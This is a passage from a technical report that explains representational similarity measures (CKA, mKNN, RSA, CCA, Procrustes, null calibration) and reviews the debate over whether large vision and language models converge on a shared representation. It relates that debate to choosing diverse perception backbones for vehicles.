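The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula uses tables of features because they are often smaller than the image tables, but both give the same result. The numerator equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two image tables, and the denominator is the product of their norms. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

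Take four images and two small models with invented features.

| Image | Model A's features | Model B's features |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 5 |
| Pedestrian at night | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 5 |
| Van by day | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 5 |
| Van at night | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 5 |

Model A has two features that depend on the object and one that depends on the light. Model B has one that depends on the object, two that depend on the light, and one that is always 5. Centring turns every 2 into 1, every 0 into −1 and every 5 into 0, so the constant feature adds nothing to the inner products. The inner products are then as follows.

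| Pair of images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| An image with itself | 3 | 3 |
| Same object, different light | 1 | −1 |
| Different object, same light | −1 | 1 |
| Different object, different light | −3 | −3 |

Each of these values appears four times in the full sixteen-entry table. Multiplying the two models' matching entries and adding the products gives 4 × (9 − 1 − 1 + 9) = 64. Each model's squared entries add up to 4 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 80, so each norm is √80, and CKA is 64/(√80 × √80) = 0.8.

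The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mKNN, is the fraction of an image's k nearest neighbours in model A that are also among its k nearest neighbours in model B, averaged over all images. With k = 1, the daytime pedestrian's nearest neighbour in model A is the night-time pedestrian, at a distance of 2, while the daytime van is 2.8 away. In model B those distances are swapped, so the nearest neighbour is the daytime van. The nearest neighbours of the other three images also differ between the models, so mKNN is 0. Two models can therefore have a CKA of 0.8 even though every image's nearest neighbour differs between them.

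With k = 2, however, each image has the same two neighbours in both models, so mKNN rises from 0 to 1. The choice of k matters much less with thousands of images, where researchers often use k = 10, but a published mKNN score still means little unless k is reported.

Rotating, reflecting or reordering a model's features, or scaling them all by the same factor, does not change its CKA with another model. Stretching some directions relative to others does, and models A and B differ only in such stretching. Both contain the object and the light, but A gives more weight to the object. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity by arguing that the directions with the most variation tend to be similar in networks trained from different random starts, and that distances between images depend mostly on those directions.

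### RSA, CCA, Procrustes distance and stitching

Other measures applied to the same four images give scores across the whole range.

| Measure | Score on the four images |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.00 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.66 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.50 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 0.00 |

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of images in each model, six distances in this case, and correlates the two lists, usually by rank, to test whether the models order the pairs alike from most to least similar. RSA is closely related to CKA. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, note that centred tables of squared distances carry the same information as the tables of inner products. RSA's main weakness for this purpose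 is that it counts every pair equally. Among 10,000 images there are about 50 million pairs, and at most 0.2% of them join an image to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two models could therefore disagree about most close neighbours and still have a high RSA score.

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds a weighted mix of A's features and a weighted mix of B's features that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then finds further mixes, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Stretching doesn't change these correlations, so models A and B get a perfect score. CCA can therefore show that two models contain the same information in linear form, but not that the information dominates one model and is barely present in the other.

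CCA also needs many images. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same score to every representation with at least as many features as images, provided the features are not redundant. Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of minor directions. SVCCA discards directions with little variation before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the features.

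To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random starts. For every layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time. Two versions of plain CCA were correct 1.4% and 10.6% of the time, and SVCCA and PWCCA did little better. This is a good reason to prefer CKA for matching layers of similar networks, but it doesn't establish what a given CKA value means for networks from different developers.

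Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of points remain after rotating and reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible. If one model has fewer features, it gets extra features set to zero. The measure is sensitive to differences in the actual distances between points, including stretching, but you can't tell from the single total whether the misfit comes from a few images or from all of them. The similarity score in the table is 1 minus the remaining distance as a fraction of the representation's size, following Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

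Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. As Huh and colleagues describe it, an engineer connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible at that point, apart from differences the added layer can correct. In the study that introduced the method, a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of places still performed well when joined, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

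For a vehicle maker, stitching would mean connecting backbone A to the readout built for backbone B through a small trained layer. If the combination works, A's features contain the information B's readout uses. But the layer is trained to make the combination work, so it may rely on information that is only a minor part of A's features. In the four-image example, the layer could convert A's features into B's exactly.

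Such disagreements also occur with real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) reports that widely used measures often disagree on basic questions, such as whether deep networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement to what each measure compares. mKNN depends only on which images are neighbours, while CKA, CCA and RSA depend on numerical quantities such as similarities, correlations or distances. A report that two models are "similar" therefore needs to specify the measure.

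### Wide models score high by chance

Suppose the features of two models are independent random numbers, drawn from the same bell curve, with d features for each of n images. The models have nothing in common, yet their raw linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 features and 1,024 images, that is about 0.5. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a more general approximation for models of widths dA and dB:

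chance CKA ≈ √[ dA · dB / ((dA + n + 1)(dB + n + 1)) ]

The cause is the diagonal of each table, which compares each image with itself. Those entries are large and positive in both models, so their products raise the score even if the models are unrelated. In the four-image example, the diagonal contributes 36 of the numerator's 64. As random features get wider, the inner products between different images shrink relative to the diagonal. The diagonal then dominates both tables, which makes them look increasingly alike, and CKA approaches 1.

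Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the effect with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at pictures. They compared the recordings with the features of two image-recognition networks, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. With magnetic recordings, raw CKA was as high after shuffling as before. It was also high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. A high raw score was therefore not enough to show that the networks and the brain represented the pictures similarly.

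Chance also inflates the score of models that do have something in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić analysed pairs of random models with a shared signal and proved that, for a fixed number of images, raw CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, however weak the signal. If the true CKA is 0.25, for example, measuring it with as many images as features gives about 0.63.

mKNN is almost immune to this problem. If two models are unrelated, each of an image's k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other. That is the expected chance score, about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024, and it doesn't depend on width. RSA's chance score also stays near zero in Gröger, Wen and Brbić's tests, because it is a correlation that can be negative as easily as positive.

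One remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for its absence. In the brain study, it gave zero for random and shuffled data and a small positive score for one of the two kinds of real recording. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so debiasing can't remove the bias entirely. They propose a related distance whose square can be estimated without bias, and they show that the error in estimating the distance shrinks as the numbers of images and features grow, however complex the images are.

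Another remedy is to use far more images than features. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) combines this with debiased CKA, using 25,000 samples for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 features. After shuffling, the scores were at most 0.00054. Large samples also make the results more repeatable. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, linear CKA was stable across repeated draws of 10,000 images. A version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images, because it depends more on which images are in the sample.

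### Searching many layers raises the score

A backbone computes features at every layer, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond. Researchers therefore often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For two models with 24 layers each, that means 576 comparisons. Some pairs will score higher than others by chance even if the models are unrelated, so chance inflates the highest score.

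Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum chance score across layer pairs exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This bound grows slowly, so searching over layers inflates scores less than using too few images does. But large models tend to be deeper and wider than small ones, so both effects raise their scores. Raw similarity scores can therefore rise with model size even if the models' actual similarity doesn't.

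### A few images or directions can decide the score

Linear CKA weights each direction in feature space according to how much the features vary along it. In the four-image example, model A varies by 8 units along the object direction and 4 along the light direction, while model B varies by 4 and 8. CKA is then (8 × 4 + 4 × 8)/80, or 0.8 again. If both models also varied by 100 units along a third direction on which they matched perfectly, such as how much sky the picture contains, CKA would rise to 0.998, even though the models would still differ on objects and light as much as before.

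Something similar happens in trained networks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces the very high CKA among many successive layers of large networks to a small group of images with unusually large features. These images shared something simple, such as background colour. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random start. Dropping the 10% of images with the strongest effect eliminated the high similarity in all three networks examined, and in one of them dropping 1% was enough.

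The weighting can also hide differences that matter. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Ding and colleagues that removing directions with little variation barely changes CKA, even if a classifier trained on the remaining features becomes significantly less accurate. If the directions that separate dark clothing from a dark background vary little in a backbone's features, losing them would hardly change its CKA with another model.

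Outliers can have the opposite effect and make similar models look different. Davari and colleagues compared one network's features for 10,000 images with a copy in which they had moved the features of a single image. CKA fell sharply as they moved that image further away, even though the other images stayed in place. When they moved groups of images in a direction that preserved the boundaries between classes, CKA quickly fell to zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. The single image had to move a long way, so this may be uncommon in practice. The researchers nevertheless advise particular caution with openly available pretrained models, because users don't know or control how the developers trained them, and they recommend using several measures.

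### Null calibration

Shuffling the images is a way to check for chance similarity with any measure. Gröger and colleagues turned this check into a general correction called null calibration, which compares a score with the scores obtained when the two models' representations are no longer matched image by image. For one pair of layers, it works as follows.

1. Compute the similarity score s for the correctly paired features.
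2. Shuffle the rows of model B's features, so that A's features for one image are paired with B's features for another, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. The researchers use 200 to 500 shuffles.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the threshold τ that separates roughly the top 5% from the rest. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
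4. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Perfect similarity still scores 1, and any similarity that often arises from shuffling scores 0. The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the proportion of all the scores, real and shuffled, that are at least as high as the real one. With 200 shuffles, it can't be smaller than 1/201, or about 0.005.

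The four-image example shows why this is necessary. There are 24 ways to pair A's rows with B's, including the correct one, and their average CKA is 0.6. Twelve of them give a CKA of 0.8 or more, so the 0.8 is not evidence of similarity. Four give a CKA of 1, so even a perfect score on these four images would not be convincing.

Shuffling also has the advantage of using the models' real features. The formula d/(n + d) assumes that features vary equally in all directions, but most of a real model's variation lies in a few. The average CKA over all shuffles is exactly √(DA · DB)/(n − 1), where D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions a model's features effectively use. In the example, D is 1.8 for each model, so the average is 1.8/3 = 0.6. Two backbones with 1,024 features each can have different participation ratios and therefore different chance scores, which shuffling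 accounts for automatically.

If researchers report the highest score among many layer pairs, they have to calibrate that maximum. In each round, they shuffle the images once, apply the new order to every layer of model B, recompute the scores for all layer pairs, and keep the highest. After K rounds, they compare the real maximum with the K shuffled maxima, using the same threshold and formula as before. Using one order for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, which affects how many independent chances there are to find a high score.

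Gröger and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose true similarity they knew. They generated unrelated features with 128 to 2,048 dimensions for 128 to 4,096 samples, using both bell-shaped distributions and distributions with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of features to samples, while calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the method falsely detected similarity in at most about 5% of cases, as intended. When the researchers added a shared signal, detection improved quickly as the signal grew stronger. When they added so much noise that the signal was undetectable, raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6, but calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

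The test of the version for layer searches used pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers. The highest raw CKA increased with the number of layers. The highest score also increased when each pair of layers was calibrated separately, because comparing more pairs still raises the maximum. The effect disappeared only when the maximum itself was calibrated.

In the same paper, calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased CKA that Murphy and colleagues recommend. This agreement is reassuring because debiasing removes the diagonal by algebra, whereas calibration estimates its effect by shuffling. Calibration removed most of the apparent convergence of large models as measured by CKA, but not as measured by mKNN. A later study of convergence by You and colleagues also uses the method.

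Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point found by shuffling doesn't correct the bias from sampling too few images or neurons. Sampling too few neurons is mostly a problem in neuroscience, where an experiment records only a small fraction of the cells in a brain region, whereas an engineer with access to a backbone has all of its features. But sampling too few images is a problem for perception too, because shuffling images of sunny streets can't show how similar two models' representations are in fog.

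The method assumes that, if the models were unrelated, any image could be swapped with any other. Successive video frames from one drive break this assumption because they are nearly identical, so almost any two models will treat them as neighbours. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles, for example to images within the same group. A vehicle maker could shuffle frames only within a drive, or use one frame from each scene.

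Calibration is also limited because it only tests whether two models are completely unrelated. Two competent vision models never are, since both respond to what is in the picture, so a calibrated score above zero is expected. There is no agreed value above which two backbones count as too similar, and Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no true scale to check a score against.

### What a CKA of 0.8 tells a buyer

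Suppose a supplier reports that its backbone has a CKA of 0.8 with the one a vehicle maker already uses. The meaning of that score depends first on how many images the supplier used. The table shows the score that unrelated models with independent, normally distributed features would get by chance, and the value of the 0.8 after rescaling to set that chance score to zero.

| Images | Features in each model | Chance score | What remains of 0.8 |
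|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

If the supplier used plenty of images, or a debiased or calibrated score, and didn't search through the layers for the best match, a score of 0.8 means that the two backbones arrange those images similarly along the directions in which their features vary most. They may still disagree about which images are closest to one another, as the four-image example showed. If the supplier measured CKA on web photographs, the backbones also may not arrange night-time roads similarly.

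Even a score measured on the maker's own roads is a poor measure of similarity on the hardest frames. If 100 of 10,000 frames are hard, only about 2% of the entries in each table involve a hard frame. Unless those frames have unusually large features, the two backbones could arrange them completely differently and still score about 0.8. Raw CKA computed on the hard frames alone would also be unreliable, because with 100 frames and 1,024 features it could exceed 0.9 by chance.

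A low score is also ambiguous. A CKA of 0.2 might mean that the backbones organise scenes differently, or that one of them places a few unusual images far from the rest. In Davari and colleagues' experiment, CKA fell to zero while the same linear classifier still worked on both sets of features. Two channels that differ only in this way could use the same readout and make the same mistakes.

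## Are large models converging on one shared representation?

Researchers have used these similarity measures most prominently to argue about whether large models are converging on one representation. If models from all developers are converging, two backbones that differ usefully today may differ less after the next upgrade, and a second developer would be less useful with each upgrade. In 2024, four MIT researchers proposed that this convergence is under way. By late 2026 their proposal had several critics, who also disagreed with one another, and much of the argument concerned the same 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

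### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the shared representation would describe the events that produced them.

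The researchers suggest three causes. One is that as developers train models on more data and more tasks, fewer representations can do everything required. For example, many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but fewer of them also work for judging distances, reading signs and counting people.

Another cause of convergence is model size. If one representation is the best possible for a given kind of training, small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to it, and so to each other. Models from different developers can converge this way only if their training objectives have similar best solutions, which may not be true of a model that learns from captions and one that learns from images alone.

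The remaining cause is a bias towards simplicity. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend towards simple fits even when their training doesn't require them. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow stronger with size, which would narrow the range of solutions that large networks reach.

### What contrastive learners would converge on

To work out what the shared representation might contain, Huh and colleagues imagine a world made of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, so observing an event loses no information.

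They then consider a contrastive learner, a model that trains by telling matching pairs from random ones. It receives two observations and has to judge whether they came from nearby moments or from moments picked at random. The best judgement depends on how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, which a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI, expresses:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

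Suppose zebra crossings appear in 1% of moments, pedestrians in 1%, and both together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01% of moments. They appear together 50 times as often as that, so their PMI is the natural log of 50, or about 3.9. The researchers show that, if the world is smooth enough, the learner does best when the inner product of two observations' features equals their PMI, apart from a constant. Each event has one picture and one description, so two pictures occur together exactly as often as their matching descriptions do. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on text therefore end up with the same table of inner products.

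Real data on colours offer some support. Arranging colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs roughly matches how similar they look to people, and so does arranging them separately by how language models represent their names.

Real cameras violate the assumption that observations lose no information, for example when they film the pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit street. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases and suggest that two models would then agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share.

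Even in the ideal world, the models converge on the statistics of what they have observed. The researchers expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, which would not remove them. If all the developers' images share a gap, that gap could therefore persist in the representation their models converge on.

### The test on 1,024 captioned pictures

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave each Wikipedia picture to a range of vision models and its caption to a range of language models. They computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

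Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also had representations more similar to those of the language models. CLIP, which learned from captions, was the most similar to the language models, but the similarity fell after further training on ImageNet labels.

The scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is more than chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the models. Some of it probably comes from the captions, since alignment rose in another test when they used longer descriptions of the same pictures.

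The choice of measure mattered too. The researchers first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred mKNN because it ignores how models compare unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a sensible reason, but the theory concerns all the inner products, while the evidence covers only which items are near each other.

They also concede that robotics has no standard way of representing the world comparable to those for images and text, and that some of the convergence may come from researchers' shared habits and hardware. Their argument covers only systems that have to do well at many tasks. A system with one narrow job, such as their example of an autonomous vehicle that follows lanes on a highway, may do better with a shortcut. A perception channel falls in between, because its backbone learned general features but its readout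 has a single job.

### Calibration weakens the trend for some measures

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 1,024 pairs, twelve language models and seventeen vision models (204 combinations), using shuffled captions for null calibration. For each measure, they calculated how closely the scores followed the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncalibrated | After calibration |
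|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, but found little evidence that the overall arrangement of items converges. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA restricted to very close items showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. Comparisons of video and language models showed the same contrast between CKA and mKNN, although the mKNN trend appeared only with the larger video models.

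Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. If two models arrange all items alike, each item has the same neighbours in both. But the neighbours can also match when the overall arrangements differ, as happens for k = 2 in the earlier four-image example.

### Neighbours among 15 million items

It is questionable to call nearest neighbours "local" in a collection of only 1,024 pictures, because the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how two models can find good but different matches in a larger collection. A vision model may find another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

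To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 pictures as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection searched for neighbours, to 15 million image-text pairs. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On average, the two models went from sharing more than one of the ten nearest neighbours for each query to sharing one for about every twelve queries. The lower score is still more than ten thousand times chance, but Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance is not enough to show convergence.

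The score stayed stable when k grew with the gallery to cover the nearest 1% of items. In a gallery of 15 million, that means 150,000 neighbours, so the models agree on broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so by this measure the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues called local were already coarse.

A larger gallery should lower any pair's score, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged galleries. The steep fall when a vision model was paired with a language model therefore reflects a difference between images and text, not just the larger search.

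Short captions explain only part of that difference. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write ImageNet captions of up to 500 words, and alignment stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even with long captions, image-text pairs reached only 51 to 58% of the RSA score of vision-model pairs, and 83 to 92% of their CKA score, which depends largely on a few dominant directions. The models agreed best on the three strongest directions and less as the comparison included weaker ones.

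### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend predicted later models. They assembled 55 language models and extended the line fitted to the 2024 set to newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' alignment with DINOv2 levelled off, and the old line predicted that alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The line did somewhat better when the researchers measured capability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but many recent models are close to the maximum on such tests.

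Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) that the trend continues if the captions are good enough. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3. The correlation between alignment and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones.

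The two results are compatible. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across older and newer models, and a curve that rises and then flattens can still produce a correlation of 0.66. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the newest models follow the earlier trend, which is a harder test. Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their evidence concerns the same coarse agreement.

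The Wikipedia captions had kept the original scores low. On DOCCI and another well-captioned set, the best scores between vision models and specialised text models that had never trained together were above 0.3, about twice the 0.16 of 2024. This was higher than the score between CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained to match each other. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5.

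### Which items are related, and how far apart?

In September 2026, You et al. objected that earlier comparisons of mKNN and CKA had not separated two differences between the metrics. Unlike CKA, mKNN is local and ignores distances, and either property could explain why one metric shows a trend and the other doesn't.

To separate these, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. This score rose with capability much as mKNN did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

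You et al. then also required the distances to agree. They gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more the two models' distances for it differed, and they steadily increased this penalty.

| Mismatch in distance that cuts a weight to 0.37 | mKNN retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2.7 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| About 10% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| About 1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

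The local and global scores fell almost together, so You and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between relations and distances. The sharp drop in the last row comes from a very demanding test. All three mKNN figures are roughly what would result if the distances differed by about a sixth on average, with small mismatches more common than large ones. The change in the trend is better evidence than the drop. As the penalty grew harsher, more capable models lost their advantage over less capable ones, so greater capability did not seem to bring the distances into close agreement.

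### An attempt to put the rival tests in order

A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that researchers in the dispute had applied tests of different strength to the same models. They arranged the tests in a lattice, where one test ranks above another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. The top test requires agreement on all distances, and the next requires agreement only on their order. Below that, the lattice splits into two branches, one leading to agreement on neighbour sets and the other to agreement on spanning trees. Huh and colleagues claimed the strongest kind of agreement, but their evidence came from tests near the bottom of the lattice.

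The ordering also exposed weaknesses in the critics' evidence. A minimum spanning tree must link each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The tree therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test and is weak evidence of global agreement. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs, but the researchers could not establish that these links increase with model size.

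Shi and colleagues also question the calibration result. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest CKA score among all pairs of layers. Shi and colleagues show that the threshold for this maximum depends on the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match. If the highest chance score grows faster with model size than the real maximum does, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families.

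| Language-model family | Uncalibrated | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated and uncalibrated trends had the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems fair, though the evidence is limited. Two of the families have only three sizes each, and on LLaMA-1 the trend also reversed when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, which they had not expected.

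The lattice does not support the strong form of the hypothesis. Two models could rank all distances alike and differ only because one stretches the scale. Shi and colleagues looked for such a stretch between vision and language models. Beyond a straight-line fit, it explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch, so the models differ in which items they place closer together.

### Shared attributes and shared training pairs

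Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models can share neighbours but not distances. They treat a representation as a sum of attributes, such as "person", "dark" and "wet road". Good models agree on which attributes an item has, because that is a fact about the item, but how much each attribute counts depends on the model's training. Items that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every good model, while their exact distances vary. The two models in the four-image example differed in this way.

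Their account also includes noise from limited data, which they tested on English words. Pairs of language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of a word's frequency, as it would be if each model were estimating from a limited sample. If the same is true of images, two backbones will be less alike on rare scenes than their average similarity suggests. That could help a redundant system, but it could also mean that both models represent rare scenes badly, in different ways.

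Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, emphasize the training pairs. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar features to two views of the same thing, under a constraint that stops it from giving everything the same features. Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPAs trained separately on images and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs link the same states of the world. Like Huh and colleagues, they assume an ideal world in which observations lose no information. They also assume perfect training.

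Developers often pair two crops of one photograph. The crops share a viewpoint and lighting, which captions seldom mention, and a model may use some of its features to record them. Two separate photographs of a scene, or two people's captions for it, share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model with 109 million parameters on pairs of the second kind. It scored 0.184 with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. Ordinary next-word training on the same text needed 42 times as many samples to reach the same alignment, so the choice of text doesn't explain the advantage. A high alignment score can therefore result from how a developer builds training pairs, even if the model isn't large or generally capable.

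Early evidence suggests that models also converge in how they use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation approximately maps the directions that make one model produce particular words onto the matching directions in another. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to one region of an image changed the object that a vision-language model named there. Because vision-language models also learn from text, this is weaker evidence about vision models trained without captions.

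### Which claims survive

Vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance, and this result has held in every test so far. All 204 pairs passed after calibration, both for neighbours and for spanning trees. The agreement on broad categories is equally well supported, since it held at every gallery size.

The claim that more capable models agree more is less secure. In a gallery of a million Wikipedia items, Koepke and colleagues found that the trend disappeared when they counted each item's 10 nearest neighbors and returned when they counted the nearest 1%. Huh and colleagues had capped unusually large feature values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the rank correlation between mKNN and model size went from 0.84 to −0.92. A trend that can reverse when one preprocessing step is omitted is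 a poor basis for predicting how similar the next generation of backbones will be.

No experiment has shown image and text models converging on one representation. Their representations differ in which items are close neighbours in large collections and in the exact distances between items. Researchers have not settled whether the overall arrangements of items are becoming more alike.

### What the dispute means for a second channel

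The dispute is mostly about images and text, so it bears most directly on a camera channel paired with a non-camera channel. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a pedestrian in dark clothes but not the colour of a traffic light. Huh and colleagues expect such differences in information to limit convergence, and Koepke and colleagues cite a study that found weaker alignment for models trained purely on three-dimensional data. Both are reasons to expect more diversity from a second kind of sensor, although none of these experiments tested lidar on a road.

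A language-based channel is a more doubtful case. The language models in these experiments received only captions, not the pictures. A vehicle has nobody to write captions, so its language model would have to get its information from a sensor. If that sensor is a camera feeding CLIP or a similar encoder, the language model can use only what the encoder passes on, and for redundancy it counts as another camera channel.

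Both channels must group pedestrians together and separate them from vans to be useful, so agreement on broad categories is not alarming in itself. The danger is that both place the same unusual pedestrian outside the group, and an average over 1,024 Wikipedia pictures can't show whether they do.

The evidence about two camera channels is indirect and less reassuring. Critics of convergence argue partly from the finding that two vision models are much more alike than a vision model and a language model, so their doubts about images and text are no reason to expect two vision backbones to differ. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem also suggests that the backbones would be similar. If two developers train on similar images and pair them by the same rule, their models solve nearly the same problem and, in the ideal case, reach nearly the same solution.

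## How alike are vision backbones from different developers?

There are theoretical reasons to expect two developers' vision backbones to be alike, and there is also direct evidence. Researchers have compared the features of dozens of vision models, mostly to study convergence or training methods. They rarely group the models by developer, so a buyer has to infer the developer's effect from these comparisons.

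### Do better vision models resemble each other more?

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another. For each of 19 image-classification tasks, they trained a linear classifier on each model's features and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and calculated the average mKNN score within each group, using the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places.

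Huh and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks were more alike. These models formed a tight cluster, while weaker ones varied much more.

If the trend holds among the backbones a vehicle maker would consider, picking the best model from each developer would produce the least diverse pair available. A weaker second backbone might make the pair more diverse, but its extra misses could cancel the benefit.

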